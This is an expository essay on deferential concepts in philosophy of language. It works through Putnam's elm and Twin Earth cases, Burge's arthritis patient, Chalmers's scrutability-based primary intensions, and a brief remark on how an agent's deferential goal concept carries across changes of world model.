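# Deferential Concepts in Two-Dimensional Semantics and the Scrutability of Goals

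## Deference, primary intensions and scrutability

People often use words without being able to work out exactly what they apply to. Someone might ask for an elm table or complain of arthritis but rely on botanists or doctors to say which trees or ailments the word covers. David Chalmers, in *Glossary (for Constructing the World)*, calls a use of an expression *deferential* when its referent depends on how others in the linguistic community use the expression. Similarly, a concept is deferential when what it applies to depends on the usage of people other than the thinker.

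Two-dimensional semantics is a family of theories that give an expression two semantic values. One specifies what the expression picks out in alternative possible worlds, given how the actual world is. The other specifies how its reference depends on how the actual world turns out to be. Deference to experts looks like a case of that dependence. For example, if botanists turned out to use "elm" for some other tree, the buyer who asked for an elm table would turn out to have asked for a table made of that tree. Philosophers disagree about whether deference is such a case, and about what follows for the larger project of describing the world in a small vocabulary and deriving everything else from that description.

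### The elms and the arthritis patient

Two thought experiments of the 1970s made deference a topic in the philosophy of language. In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), the American philosopher Hilary Putnam set out to refute a pair of assumptions he found in almost all earlier theories. The first was that knowing a word's meaning is a matter of being in a certain psychological state, one that presupposes the existence of nobody but its subject. The second was that a word's meaning determines its extension, the set of things the word is true of. Together they entail that two people in the same psychological state must use a word with the same extension.

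Putnam argues that "meanings" just "ain't in the head", and one of his examples is himself. He cannot tell an elm from a beech, and he says his concept of an elm is exactly the same as his concept of a beech, yet his word "elm" refers to elms. To rule out the suggestion that a hidden difference in his mind explains this, he imagines Twin Earth, a planet almost exactly like Earth, except that its English speakers swap the words "elm" and "beech". A molecule-for-molecule duplicate of him lives there, with the same dispositions and the same verbalized thoughts, but the duplicate means beech by "elm". Since the two men are internally identical, nothing inside either of them determines which trees the word refers to.

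Putnam's positive proposal is a *division of linguistic labor*. Some people wear gold rings, some sell them, and some can tell whether a ring is really gold. Everyone to whom gold matters needs the word, but only the experts need to know the test, because the others can ask them. The community as a whole therefore possesses the criteria for "gold", though most of its members do not. Putnam conjectured that every linguistic community has at least some words of this sort. He gave "chair" as an example of a word that doesn't depend on a division of labor.

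The same essay contains a more famous example, which differs from the elm case. On Twin Earth the liquid in the rivers and lakes looks and tastes like water but has a long chemical formula, which Putnam abbreviates to XYZ. In 1750 no chemist on either planet could have told the two liquids apart, but Putnam argues that "water" already applied to H2O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth. There were no experts to defer to, and he says that the case does not involve the division of labor, or not in the way the elms do. The local liquid determines what the word applies to. Other speakers have only a minor role. When someone points at a glass and says "this is water", the definition presupposes that the stuff in the glass is the same liquid as most of what the speaker and the rest of the community have called "water". A speaker in 1750 could have found samples unaided, by their taste and by looking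 in lakes, whereas Putnam could not pick out the elms in a row of trees.

In *Individualism and the mental*, Tyler Burge (1979) extended the point from the reference of words to the content of thoughts. He describes a patient, called Bert in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language*, who has many true beliefs about arthritis, such as that he has had it for years, that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, and that stiffening joints are a symptom. He also believes that it has now spread to his thigh. His doctor says this is impossible because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. Bert is surprised, gives up the belief, and asks what might be wrong with his thigh.

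Burge then imagines Bert's life over again with the same bodily history, the same sensations and the same words heard and spoken at the same moments. The only difference is that physicians, lexicographers and informed laymen also apply "arthritis" to various other rheumatoid ailments, including the trouble in Bert's thigh. Burge concludes that Bert in this second life has no beliefs about *arthritis*, since no word he knows means arthritis and it is hard to see how he could have picked up the notion. So his social environment makes the contents of his thoughts differ between the two lives, even though everything physical and experiential about him, taken in isolation, is the same.

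The argument depends mostly on that final step, which Burge describes as an interpretation of the imagined case or an addition to it. One could reject the step by saying that Bert always had a private concept that covered thighs as well as joints, so his belief about his thigh was true. His reaction to the doctor counts against this. If he had a private concept, he would have learned only that doctors use the word differently, and he would have had no reason to withdraw his belief. Bert behaves like someone who meant what doctors mean by "arthritis" and was wrong about it, though the case would be less clear if he had refused the correction. Unlike Putnam, who knows that he cannot tell the trees apart, Bert thinks he can apply the word perfectly well. Deference therefore need not be a conscious policy, and it may show only in whose corrections a person accepts.

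### Considering a world as actual and as counterfactual

To say where deference might fit in a theory of meaning, we need the notion of an *intension*, a function that takes a possible world and returns an expression's extension there. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" may apply to exactly the same animals, but in some possible worlds they apply to different ones, so their intensions differ. Rudolf Carnap hoped that two expressions would differ in intension exactly when it is informative to learn that they apply to the same things. Saul Kripke's work on names and natural kinds undermined this hope. He argued that if water is in fact H2O, then it is H2O in every possible world, so "water" and "H2O" have the same intension, even though people had to discover by experiment that water is H2O.

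Two-dimensional semantics addresses this by distinguishing two ways of applying a word to a possible world. In the XYZ-world, the clear drinkable liquid in the speaker's rivers and lakes is XYZ. To consider this world *as actual* is to suppose that things have turned out that way and that chemists have been wrong all along. On that supposition, water is XYZ. To consider it *as counterfactual* is to hold fixed that the liquid around us is H2O and ask how things would have been had XYZ filled the lakes. The lakes would then have contained no water, only something resembling it. English marks the difference by mood. The indicative "if the lakes contain XYZ, water is XYZ" and the subjunctive "if the lakes had contained XYZ, they would not have contained water" both sound right.

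In *Two-Dimensional Semantics*, Chalmers uses a matrix to show what "water" refers to in different worlds. Each row fixes which world is actual, and each column gives a world to evaluate as counterfactual.

| | H2O-world as counterfactual | XYZ-world as counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| **H2O-world as actual** | H2O | H2O |
| **XYZ-world as actual** | XYZ | XYZ |

V(a, w) is the entry in row a and column w, and @ is the world that is really actual. The *secondary intension* of "water" is the function that takes each w to V(@, w). Because the actual world is an H2O-world, this function is the top row, which has H2O in every column. The *primary intension* takes each w to V(w, w), the diagonal from top left to bottom right. It returns H2O for the H2O-world and XYZ for the XYZ-world.

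The matrix for "H2O" has H2O in all four cells. Combining it with the matrix for "water" makes the sentence "Water is H2O" true in both cells of the top row and false in both cells of the bottom row. Its secondary intension is therefore true at every world, which is Kripke's result that the sentence is necessary. Its primary intension is false at the XYZ-world, which reflects the fact that nobody could have known that water is H2O without empirical investigation.

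Each row needs more than a possible world. Putnam placed Twin Earth somewhere in our own galaxy, so a single world can contain H2O lakes on one planet and XYZ lakes on another, and a complete map of that world would not tell a speaker which liquid is water. The speaker also needs to know where she is on the map. Two-dimensional theorists usually supply this by marking an individual and a time in the world. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Two-Dimensional Semantics* and most of the literature call the result a *centered world*. Chalmers (2004) uses the word *scenario* for a maximally specific way the actual world might be, for all one can know a priori (independently of experience). For most purposes one can picture a scenario as a centered world. For those who doubt that every coherent hypothesis about the actual world corresponds to a genuine possibility, he also shows how to build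 scenarios without possible worlds, from sentences so detailed that they leave no further question open. A primary intension is then a function from scenarios to extensions, and a secondary intension is a function from counterfactual worlds to extensions.

Theorists largely agree about secondary intensions but disagree about how to fill in the diagonal, and this disagreement bears on deference. Robert Stalnaker evaluates an utterance at a world by asking what it would express if someone made it there, even if people there use its words with entirely different meanings. If the inhabitants of a world use "tail" for legs, then "tails are legs" is true at that world by Stalnaker's method. By Chalmers's method it is false, at least for an ordinary speaker who knows what a tail is, because she describes the world with her own concept, however its inhabitants use the word. The scenario need not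 even contain an utterance of the sentence. If the diagonal worked in Stalnaker's way, every word would be sensitive to usage and deference would not stand out. On Chalmers's account most of this sensitivity disappears, and if "elm" as Putnam uses it still varies with what botanists say, that is due to his particular concept.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Two-Dimensional Semantics* (2010) reports that the use of two-dimensional semantics for words like "I" and "here" is widely accepted. It reports that the generalized version, which gives every expression an aspect of meaning accessible a priori, is still disputed, along with wider questions about apriority, modality and philosophical method.

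### Laplace's demon

So far the primary intension rests on an intuitive judgment about what water would turn out to be. Chalmers replaces this judgment with a definition that uses the idea of *scrutability*. He introduces the idea through Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in 1814 imagined an intellect that knows all the forces of nature and the positions of all things at one moment, and can analyze them. Such an intellect could know the whole future and past. In the *Introduction* (2012) to his book *Constructing the World*, Chalmers keeps Laplace's idea that a limited set of truths settles all the rest, and corrects it in stages.

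The demon needs more information to begin with. If physics is not deterministic, the laws and the present state of the world do not settle who will win tomorrow's election, so Chalmers gives the demon the distribution of physical entities through all of space and time. Many philosophers hold that a demon that had never experienced colors could not work out from physics alone what it is like to see red, so he adds truths about consciousness. A complete objective description might still not reveal that today is Tuesday, so he also gives the demon its own location in space and time. If the demon still could not work out the truths of mathematics or morality, he is willing to add their principles too. The only restriction is that the class of base truths must be *compact*, which means that it may involve only a limited range of concepts and may not use tricks such as coding the entire state of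 the world into a single number. Otherwise, one could put every truth into the base and the thesis would be trivial.

Placing the demon inside our universe creates further problems. If the universe contains no such demons, that is a truth no demon inside it could know. The demon would also need a mind as complex as the whole universe, of which it is only a part, and after predicting its own next action, it could do something else. Chalmers therefore has the demon consider the universe from outside, using conditionals of the form "if the base truths hold, then such and such is the case."

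Finally, he takes away any other empirical knowledge the demon might have. This leaves A Priori Scrutability, the thesis that there is a compact class of truths such that, for any true proposition p, an ideal reasoner would be in a position to know a priori that if the truths in the class obtain, then p. In his glossary, Chalmers defines a sentence S as *a priori scrutable* from a class of sentences C just in case the material conditional "if all of C, then S" is a priori.

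This last repair, which requires the conditional to be a priori, matters most for deferential concepts. A thinker who may draw on everything she knows can rely, without noticing it, on what she has learned about who the botanists are and how they talk. If the conditional must be a priori, any facts about usage that her verdict requires have to be stated in the antecedent. Critics are also most likely to reject this step. Perhaps our judgment that the liquid in the lakes is water depends on what experience has taught us about how to sort substances, in which case it is not a priori however much chemistry the antecedent contains. Chalmers answers that the antecedent can include whatever information we ordinarily use to reach the verdict, and that someone who suspends every other empirical belief can still see that the conditional holds. For readers who distrust apriority itself, he offers a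 fallback in which the reasoner accepts the description hypothetically and asks what it would be rational to conclude.

Chalmers and Frank Jackson propose a base of four kinds of truth, which they call PQTI. P is the physical truths, and Q is the phenomenal truths, about what it is like to be a conscious subject. I is the indexical truths, about who "I" am and when "now" is. T is a "that's all" truth, that the actual scenario is a minimal one in which P, Q and I hold. The base needs T to settle negative facts. A full inventory of physics and experience does not by itself exclude a further realm of ghosts that affects neither, so without T the demon could not conclude that there are no ghosts. Chalmers's framework requires only that some limited vocabulary be sufficient, not that the base be exactly PQTI.

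For example, "Water is H2O" can be derived from such a base. The base describes how the liquids in the speaker's surroundings look and behave, where they are found and what they consist of, without using the word "water". A reasoner who knows all this can identify the liquid that fills the lakes around her, see that it is H2O, and conclude that water is H2O. She needs only the ability to recognize, given enough detail, what the word "water" would apply to, not an explicit definition of it in the vocabulary of the base.

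### How scrutability yields primary intensions

The scrutability thesis concerns the actual world, but the demon can do the same exercise with any coherent hypothesis about what the actual world is like. Each scenario w comes with a canonical description, call it D(w), which specifies it completely. The sentence S then has a primary intension as follows, in line with Chalmers's glossary and his earlier paper:

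- S is true at w if the conditional "if D(w), then S" is a priori, in other words if S is scrutable from D(w);
- S is false at w if "if D(w), then not S" is a priori;
- otherwise S is indeterminate at w.

In the description of the XYZ-world, the speaker is among lakes of a clear drinkable liquid with the structure XYZ. A reasoner given this description concludes that water is XYZ, so "Water is XYZ" is true at that scenario and "Water is H2O" is false, which matches the diagonal of the matrix. The description must not contain the word "water", because using it would presuppose the answer the procedure is meant to give. Chalmers therefore limits canonical descriptions to indexicals such as "I" and "now" and *semantically neutral* expressions, which are those whose extension in counterfactual worlds does not depend on how the actual world turns out.

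Scrutability also keeps the definition from being empty. If a complete description of a scenario had to state separately whether water is H2O, whether Hesperus is Phosphorus, and so on for every sentence of the language, the primary intension would be a lookup table. If a small vocabulary is enough for the description, the primary intension has some structure, and it represents how a thinker gets from facts of one kind to verdicts of another.

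Chalmers derives the primary intensions of single words from those of sentences. For a name N, he looks for a neutral term M such that the description of w implies "N is M". The primary intension of N then picks out whatever M refers to in w. For a general term such as "elm", the description must imply "for every x, x is an elm if and only if x is M". For a botanist who knows elms by their leaves and bark, M might be a description of a kind of tree. For Putnam, no description of the trees alone can serve as M.

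One of Chalmers's examples involves a deferential primary intension, one whose value at a scenario depends on how certain speakers there use the word. The astronomer Leverrier introduced "Neptune" as a name for whatever was disturbing the orbit of Uranus, and in any scenario his use of the name picks out, roughly, whatever does that. In the example, his wife learns the name from him but not its connection with Uranus. To find out what "Neptune" refers to, she would examine her husband's use of it and see what fits. So, to a first approximation, her primary intension picks out whatever Leverrier refers to as "Neptune" in the scenario.

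An agent might be given a goal stated with a concept of this kind, such as planting elms, where "elm" means whatever the speakers call "elm". The extension of the goal concept then depends on the speakers as well as on the trees. If the speakers applied the word to different trees, the agent would have to plant different trees to fulfill the goal, even if no tree had changed. The agent frames its goal in a *world model*, its representation of what exists and how it behaves, and it may later replace that model with a better one that divides the world up differently. To carry the goal across, the agent must find in the new model both the speakers and the things that the old model represented as trees. It must also work out what in the new model amounts to the speakers calling something an elm before it can tell what to plant.

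## The view that deference is part of a concept's primary intension

Putnam and Burge presented their cases as a break with almost all earlier thinking about meaning. They attacked *internalism*, which Schroeter and Schroeter (2016), in *Semantic Deference versus Semantic Coordination*, define as the thesis that a thinker's internal states are enough to fix what each of her concepts refers to in every possible world. Internal states, such as her experiences and her dispositions to make judgments, are those that can be described without mentioning her actual surroundings. Botanists and doctors are part of her surroundings, so if they help to settle what "elm" and "arthritis" refer to, internalism seems to be false.

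Internalists reply that Bert gives up the belief that he has arthritis in his thigh because he takes doctors to know what the word covers. His own standard for what counts as arthritis therefore already includes what doctors mean by "arthritis". Doctors affect what he refers to, but only because he defers to them. Schroeter and Schroeter, who favor a different view, call this the accommodation strategy and present Chalmers and Jackson's work as a way of carrying it out.

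### How the reply handles the elms and the arthritis

Schroeter and Schroeter suggest that Putnam's criterion for being an elm may be "whatever satisfies the criteria the relevant experts ...". His duplicate on Twin Earth has the same criterion, but it picks out elms for Putnam and beeches for the duplicate because the experts around them differ. Putnam was therefore right that a psychological state does not determine an extension by itself. But an internalist can accept this, as long as the state determines a function from surroundings to extensions. Similarly, two people who say "here" in Oslo and in Lima refer to different places, but we don't conclude that they understand the word differently.

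The reply also distinguishes Putnam's concept of an elm from his concept of a beech, which he said were exactly the same. If he defers to experts, the concepts differ, because one depends on how experts use "elm" and the other on how they use "beech". He can't rule out by reflection alone that botanists use both words for the same kind of tree, so it makes sense for him to wonder whether elms are beeches.

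Burge's case works in the same way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Bert's counterpart Ernie, whose community applies "arthritis" more widely. Ernie would accept correction as readily as Bert, but his doctors never correct him because he is right by their standard. In *The Components of Content*, Chalmers (2002) calls content that depends only on a thinker's internal state *narrow content*, and he identifies a thought's narrow content with its primary intension. Bert and Ernie can then share narrow content even though Bert's belief is false and Ernie's is true. This is compatible with Burge's claim that they have different beliefs, because their thoughts have different secondary intensions.

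Schroeter and Schroeter set out a general argument that no such case can refute internalism. Suppose a critic describes a speaker and asks us to agree that the speaker's word refers to a certain thing. If the speaker would agree after ideal reflection on all the facts, she is disposed to give that verdict, and her primary intension can include it. If she would disagree, the internalist can say that our judgment about her word does not count against hers.

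The argument is convincing for Putnam's and Burge's cases, which get much of their force from the speaker's readiness to accept correction. It is less convincing when the speaker resists correction. In an example from *Semantic Deference and Groundedness* (Thuns 2020), someone mixes up two labels and says there are courgettes in the fridge, when it contains only cucumbers. Thuns holds that this assertion is false however much the speaker argues. If the speaker went on arguing even with all the facts before him, the internalist would have to say that his concept applied to cucumbers all along. She could add that he is still answerable for the public meaning of his words, but that would concede that listeners hold speakers to a meaning that the speakers' own criteria do not supply.

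### Verdicts in place of a definition

The definition of "elm" as "whatever the experts call 'elm'" is easy to criticize. Botanists and furniture makers may count different trees as elms, and a botanist may be joking or may have misread a label. One could add a clause to the definition for each case, but critics would probably find more cases.

Scrutability defines the primary intension by what an ideal reasoner would conclude, so Chalmers and Jackson do not need a definition. To find Putnam's criterion, one would ask, for each scenario, what he would conclude about elms if he knew everything in the description and reasoned perfectly. His criterion is whatever in his understanding would produce those conclusions. It may consist of abilities to recognize samples, habits of inference or comparisons with typical cases, and he may be unable to put it into words.

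In *Communicating and Disagreeing with Distinct Concepts*, Valente describes a similar procedure in his defense of internalism. One presents a thinker with a list of actual and imaginary cases, notes where she is disposed to apply the word, and abstracts a rule from the pattern. Valente sets no limits on what the rule may involve, and the possibilities he lists include typicality, family resemblance and the opinions of experts.

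Critics of two-dimensional semantics have sometimes overlooked this point. Scott Soames argues against the claim that names abbreviate descriptions, and Alex Byrne and James Pryor argue against the claim that everyone who uses a name knows a priori some property that singles out its bearer. Chalmers replies that his theory requires neither claim and that both are probably false. The theory requires only that certain conditionals are a priori.

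Schroeter and Schroeter list several further judgments on which a speaker's conclusions depend when a concept is deferential. She has to decide who belongs to her linguistic community. If doctors in her own country apply "arthritis" only to joints and doctors abroad apply it more widely, she may side with her own doctors or treat medicine as one international community. She also has to decide what counts as a use of the same word. The French "arthrite" may count despite its spelling, but the name of a band called Arthritis presumably doesn't. When experts disagree, she has to decide how much weight to give each, and she may give a lone dissenter little weight or find the dissenter persuasive.

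Finally, she must decide when other people's usage is too different from her own to defer to. She might learn that everyone around her has always used "arthritis" for a type of sailing boat, and that she has misunderstood them. Someone who deferred completely would conclude that arthritis is a type of boat, but most people would probably conclude that they had been using the word in their own sense. If so, they defer about exactly which conditions count as arthritis, but not about whether arthritis is an ailment. Chalmers says that the details for "arthritis" "may be less clean" than for Leverrier's wife's use of "Neptune".

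This flexibility protects the view from counterexamples but also makes it less informative. Saying that a speaker's primary intension follows her ideal verdicts leaves open what those verdicts are, and whether she has any about cases she has never considered.

### One hundred patients

With these judgments taken as given, we can write the primary intension as a function. Let K(w) be the criterion that the relevant experts at the center of scenario w attach to the word "arthritis", where the speaker's own ideal verdicts determine which experts are relevant. Then:

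P(w) = everything in w that meets K(w)

The word has no referent at w if the experts there attach no criterion to it. The center matters because a speaker defers to the doctors around her. The function uses the experts' criterion rather than a list of the cases they have diagnosed, because the list would include their mistakes and leave out everyone they had never examined.

Chalmers excludes deferential terms from canonical descriptions, just as he excludes "water", so the description of a scenario must not use "arthritis" to say who is ill. It can state which tissues are inflamed and who applies the written or spoken form "arthritis" to which conditions. Whether the basic description of a world has to include such facts is a further question.

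An invented clinic has 100 patients. Seventy have inflamed joints, 20 have a related ailment only in the thigh, and 10 are healthy. The patients' bodies are the same in three scenarios, which differ only in how people use the word "arthritis". In the *joints-only* scenario, experts apply it only to inflamed joints. In the *both-ailments* scenario, they also apply it to the thigh ailment. In the *no-word* scenario, nobody uses the word.

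The clinic's receptionist defers completely to the experts about "arthritis". We fill in her matrix by applying the experts' criterion from the row to the patients in the column. In the notation of the earlier matrix, V(a, w) is everything in w that meets K(a).

| | Joints-only as counterfactual | Both-ailments as counterfactual | No-word as counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Joints-only as actual** | 70 | 70 | 70 |
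| **Both-ailments as actual** | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| **No-word as actual** | no referent | no referent | no referent |

Her primary intension is the diagonal, which picks out 70 patients in the first scenario, 90 in the second and no one in the third. If the joints-only scenario is actual, her secondary intension is the top row, which has the same 70 patients in every column. A patient who says "I have arthritis" when his only ailment is in his thigh is wrong in the joints-only scenario and right in the both-ailments scenario. These scenarios correspond to Bert's and Ernie's situations, respectively.

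Even if "arthritis" applies to whatever experts call by that name, the disease would not disappear if everyone stopped using the word. The top right cell shows that, given that the experts actually apply the word to joints, 70 of the patients would still have had arthritis if nobody had ever used it. Usage affects which condition the receptionist is talking about, but she can then describe situations in which people talk differently or not at all.

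The distinction also explains how someone can know a contingent truth a priori. Chalmers says that for Leverrier's wife, something like "If Neptune exists, my husband refers to it as 'Neptune'" is a priori. The receptionist can likewise know a priori that if arthritis exists, the experts call it "arthritis". This conditional is true along the whole diagonal, since her word applies to nothing in the no-word scenario considered as actual. But it is not necessary, because in the no-word scenario considered as counterfactual, 70 patients have arthritis and nobody calls it anything.

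Suppose a rheumatologist defers to no one because she has her own criterion for arthritis, inflammation of the joints. Her matrix has 70 in every cell. If the joints-only scenario is actual, her concept has the same secondary intension as the receptionist's, so they agree about which patients have arthritis in every counterfactual world. But their primary intensions differ. If they were told that the both-ailments scenario is actual, the receptionist would conclude that 90 patients have arthritis, while the rheumatologist would conclude that 70 do and that her colleagues apply the word too widely.

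For this reason, Chalmers assigns primary intensions to particular uses of a word. He imagines a scenario in which an asteroid disturbs the orbit of Uranus and nobody has ever used the name "Neptune". This scenario makes the sentence "Neptune is an asteroid" true when Leverrier says it, but not when his wife says it, because she defers to his use of the name.

### What a word would refer to if someone uttered it

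Chalmers distinguishes the primary intension, which he also calls the *epistemic intension*, from the *contextual intension*. Only the contextual intension requires a token of the word, a particular spoken or written occurrence, at the center of the scenario, and it gives that token's extension. One could mistake the diagonal for a contextual intension, that is, for a record of what the word "arthritis" would refer to if someone uttered it in each scenario, much as on Stalnaker's method.

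To define a contextual intension, one must also decide which tokens count as the same word. One could count all tokens with the same spelling, or only those that belong to the same word of a language. Many theorists hold that a word of a language could not have had a different referent. If so, the doctors in the both-ailments scenario use a different word from the doctors in the joints-only scenario. The table compares the results of both ways of counting, taking the original word from the joints-only scenario.

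| Scenario | Receptionist's primary intension | Rheumatologist's primary intension | Contextual, same spelling | Contextual, same word of a language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joints-only | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Both-ailments | 90 | 70 | 90 | undefined |
| No-word | no referent | 70 | undefined | undefined |

The receptionist's column looks like the column for spelling, but the resemblance doesn't extend to whole sentences. She defers about "arthritis" but not about every word she knows, whereas a contextual intension based on spelling reinterprets all of them. Chalmers points out that in some worlds the string "bachelors are unmarried" means that horses are cows. The sentence's contextual intension is false at those worlds, so it cannot reflect our ability to know a priori that bachelors are unmarried. One could instead group tokens by their meaning for the speaker, but that already requires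 an account of that meaning.

Chalmers also argues that contextual intensions do not satisfy what he calls the Core Thesis, the condition that a sentence is a priori exactly when its primary intension is true at every scenario. Some sentences, such as "A sentence token exists", are true whenever anyone utters them. The contextual intension of this sentence is never false if tokens are grouped by language or meaning, although people know only from experience that the world contains sentences. Its epistemic intension is correctly false at any scenario without language.

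He admits that deference is the one case in which the epistemic intension may depend on tokens of the word in a scenario. If he used "water" wholly deferentially, he says, then a scenario in which the people around him used "water" for steel would make "Water is steel" true for him. Even then, the relevant tokens are other people's, or perhaps his own past ones. The referent of his current use cannot serve as the criterion, because "whatever I am now referring to" would be circular and would pick out nothing.

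The earlier example of tails and legs shows how easy it is to confuse the two kinds of intension. Stephen Yablo argues that the conditional "if 'tail' means leg, then tails are legs" is acceptable. If so, ordinary speakers seem to let usage determine what counts as a tail, even though they know what tails are.

Chalmers allows that "tails are legs" may be true by his fallback test, which depends on what a speaker should rationally conclude if she hypothetically accepts the description. By the test of apriority, the sentence is still false for someone who knows what a tail is. She would describe a normal dog as having one tail and four legs, and add that people call the legs "tails".

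A deferential speaker would give a different answer. Suppose he has heard "tail" only in conversations between breeders and takes it to mean some part of a dog. If he defers completely, "a normal dog has four tails" is true for him in the scenario where breeders use the word for legs. Since Yablo's conditional may sound right to both speakers, we cannot use it alone to tell who defers. A better test would be which earlier beliefs each of them gives up. On learning about the breeders' usage, the deferential speaker would give up his belief that a normal dog has one tail, while the ordinary speaker would keep hers and change only how she talks to breeders.

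### Recanati's deferential operator

François Recanati proposed a more explicit structure for deferential concepts in 1997. Thuns explains it using David Kaplan's distinction between the *content* of an expression, which we evaluate at possible worlds, and its *character*, the rule that determines the content in a given context. The character of "I", for example, is roughly the rule that it refers to whoever is speaking.

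Recanati introduces an operator, Rx(σ), where σ is a public word and x is the person the speaker defers to. The operator yields a concept whose character is "whatever x means by σ" and whose content is the content σ has for x. For example, a student may learn from a teacher that Cicero's prose is full of synecdoches while knowing only that a synecdoche is a figure of speech. Because the student defers to the teacher, the student can repeat the claim with the content the teacher would give it. If the prose turns out to be full of other figures of speech instead, the student's statement is false.

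In the clinic matrix, the content of the receptionist's word corresponds to a row, because it gives an extension in each counterfactual world. The character corresponds to the rule that selects a row, given who the experts are and what they mean. In the no-word scenario, the character remains but has no expert meaning to select, much as "that" fails to refer when the speaker points at nothing.

Recanati's proposal runs into difficulties because it requires a particular value for x. Thuns discusses a case from the philosopher Andrew Woodfield, in which a teacher wrongly uses "synecdoche" for metonymies in general. The student, Alf, says that Cicero's prose is full of synecdoches. A linguist replies that very few of its figures of speech are synecdoches, and Alf accepts the correction. If Alf was using the teacher's meaning, his original remark was about metonymies and may have been true, so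 the linguist's reply missed the point. If he then began deferring to the linguist, his final statement did not contradict his first one. But he plainly seems to have changed his mind about a single subject.

Thuns resolves the problem with a distinction that Philippe De Brabanter and others drew in 2005. *Epistemic deference* means taking someone's word as a reason to believe something, as when a hunter follows a more experienced companion without knowing which signs she has seen. *Semantic deference* means letting others determine what one's word means. Alf relies on his teacher, and then on the linguist, for his beliefs about Cicero, but he relies throughout on the community of experts in rhetoric for the meaning of "synecdoche". A patient may trust her doctor's diagnosis of arthritis without letting his confused theory of the disease determine what she means by "arthritis".

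The accommodation strategy can use this distinction because it uses the speaker's own verdicts to determine which experts count. If Alf learned that his teacher had the wrong definition, he would presumably say that his remark about synecdoches had been false, which would show that his criterion never depended on that particular teacher. Leverrier's wife might react differently, because her husband introduced the name "Neptune" and she may have no one else to defer to.

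### Three kinds of semantic deference

Even after we know whom a speaker treats as authoritative, we may not know what she takes from them. De Brabanter and Leclercq (2023), in *From Semantic Deference to Semantic Externalism to Metasemantic Disagreement*, distinguish three kinds of semantic deference according to what the speaker regards as the source of meaning:

- In *conventional* deference, a definition given by experts fixes the meaning. This is how they interpret Bert's use of "arthritis".
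- In *indexical* deference, the nature of the thing itself fixes the meaning, as with "water". Speakers defer to present experts provisionally, and ultimately to future experts who would have the last word on what the thing is.
- In *usage-dependent* deference, the practice of the whole community fixes the meaning. Their example is "game", for which there is no expert definition, and which Wittgenstein thought applied to activities connected only by overlapping resemblances.

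People also defer to dictionaries, parents and knowledgeable friends. De Brabanter and Leclercq do not treat this as a separate kind of deference, because speakers rely on these authorities only to the extent that they believe the authorities themselves defer to the right source.

The three kinds correspond to different primary intensions. Suppose that doctors at the clinic define arthritis as inflammation of the joints, and that later research shows the thigh ailment to be the same disease. Suppose also that ordinary people apply the word only to adults with inflamed joints, and that 10 of the 70 patients with inflamed joints are children. A speaker who defers to the present medical definition would count 70 cases of arthritis. One who defers to the nature of the disease would also count the thigh cases, for a total of 90, and one who defers to the practice of the whole community would count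 60.

The indexical kind is the hardest to classify as deference in the sense used so far. If every expert were mistaken about the disease, the word would still apply to whatever the disease really was. The primary intension then depends on the disease and on which samples people originally had in mind. The experts' opinions are evidence about the intension's value but do not determine it. For "water", this is Putnam's original example, in which deference to experts had no essential role.

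De Brabanter and Leclercq describe all three kinds as forms of externalism, and have argued elsewhere that semantic externalism is a consequence of semantic deference. This need not conflict with the accommodation strategy, because they are concerned with where speakers think a word's meaning comes from, and reserve "internalist" for speakers who rely on their own understanding. Chalmers and Jackson can agree that Bert defers to doctors and still claim that his internal states explain why he does so and which of the doctors' opinions he would accept.

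De Brabanter and Leclercq also observe that a speaker may defer differently for different words, and that two speakers may defer differently for the same word. Chalmers's theory can represent this by giving each speaker's use of a word its own primary intension. Critics argue, however, that criteria that vary this much cannot be what makes two people share a concept.

### When experts count genes differently

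Deference works most smoothly when experts agree. In *A Critique of David Chalmers' and Frank Jackson's Account of Concepts*, Brigandt (2013) examines the word "gene", on which they disagree. Classical geneticists, whose concept of the gene dates from the 1920s, identified genes by their effects on an organism's observable traits. From the 1960s, molecular biologists identified them as stretches of DNA that code for a product such as a protein. The two methods can give different counts. In a region called the achaete-scute complex, classical studies in the 1970s suggested five genes, and molecular research in the 1980s found four.

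Molecular biologists also differ among themselves about what counts as one gene. A cell copies DNA into RNA and may then keep different pieces of the RNA at different times, so one stretch of DNA produces several proteins. A biologist could call this one gene with many products or several overlapping genes. In other cases, separate stretches of DNA, possibly on different chromosomes, contribute RNA to a single protein. A biologist could call each stretch a gene or call them together one gene spread across the genome. Brigandt argues that the choice depends on what a biologist is trying to explain, and that the same person may choose differently on different occasions.

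Suppose a newspaper reader asks how many genes there are at the achaete-scute complex, and means by "gene" whatever the experts mean. The experts disagree, so there is no single criterion K(w) for her to borrow. Chalmers's theory allows that her question may have no determinate answer, since a primary intension can be indeterminate at a scenario. It also allows that her use of the word may depend on the conversation, so that she defers to molecular biologists when she discusses proteins and to classical geneticists when she discusses inheritance. The case therefore does not contradict the view, but it shows that deferring to experts can leave much for the speaker's own understanding to settle. A reader who has never heard of the disagreement may have no disposition to settle it either way.

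Indexical deference would not help her much. With a disease, further research may reveal a single underlying condition that settles the disputed cases. But Brigandt reports that further discoveries about DNA led biologists to adopt more definitions of "gene".

Brigandt's main objections concern the experts' own concepts. He argues that two-dimensional semantics assumes that anyone who has a concept could say how it applies in every scenario, given enough information and reasoning. In the 1970s, biologists generally assumed that each gene had one product. Their understanding of "gene" probably didn't already determine how the term applies when a protein is assembled from separate pieces of DNA. A defender could say that their primary intension was indeterminate in such scenarios, but then the biologists who later adopted a definite answer changed their concept. Brigandt also objects that the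 theory cannot explain why such a change was rational. He suggests that the meaning of a scientific term should also include the epistemic goal for which scientists use it, such as predicting patterns of inheritance or explaining how cells make proteins.

A defender might answer that a theory of what a concept applies to need not explain why scientists replace one concept with another. This seems a fair reply for the experts, but it leaves a problem for those who defer to them. Suppose the newspaper reader saw a report in the 1970s that the region contained five genes, and another in the 1980s that it contained four. If she borrows the criterion of whichever experts are prominent at the time, both reports may have been true by her criterion, just as "the president is a Democrat" can be true in one decade and false in the next. But she would naturally take the later report to correct the earlier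 one, as Alf took the linguist to correct him. To get this result, the defender must say that her criterion in the 1970s already gave authority to biologists working a decade later, who were counting genes for a different purpose.

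## The view that speakers share concepts through a common tradition

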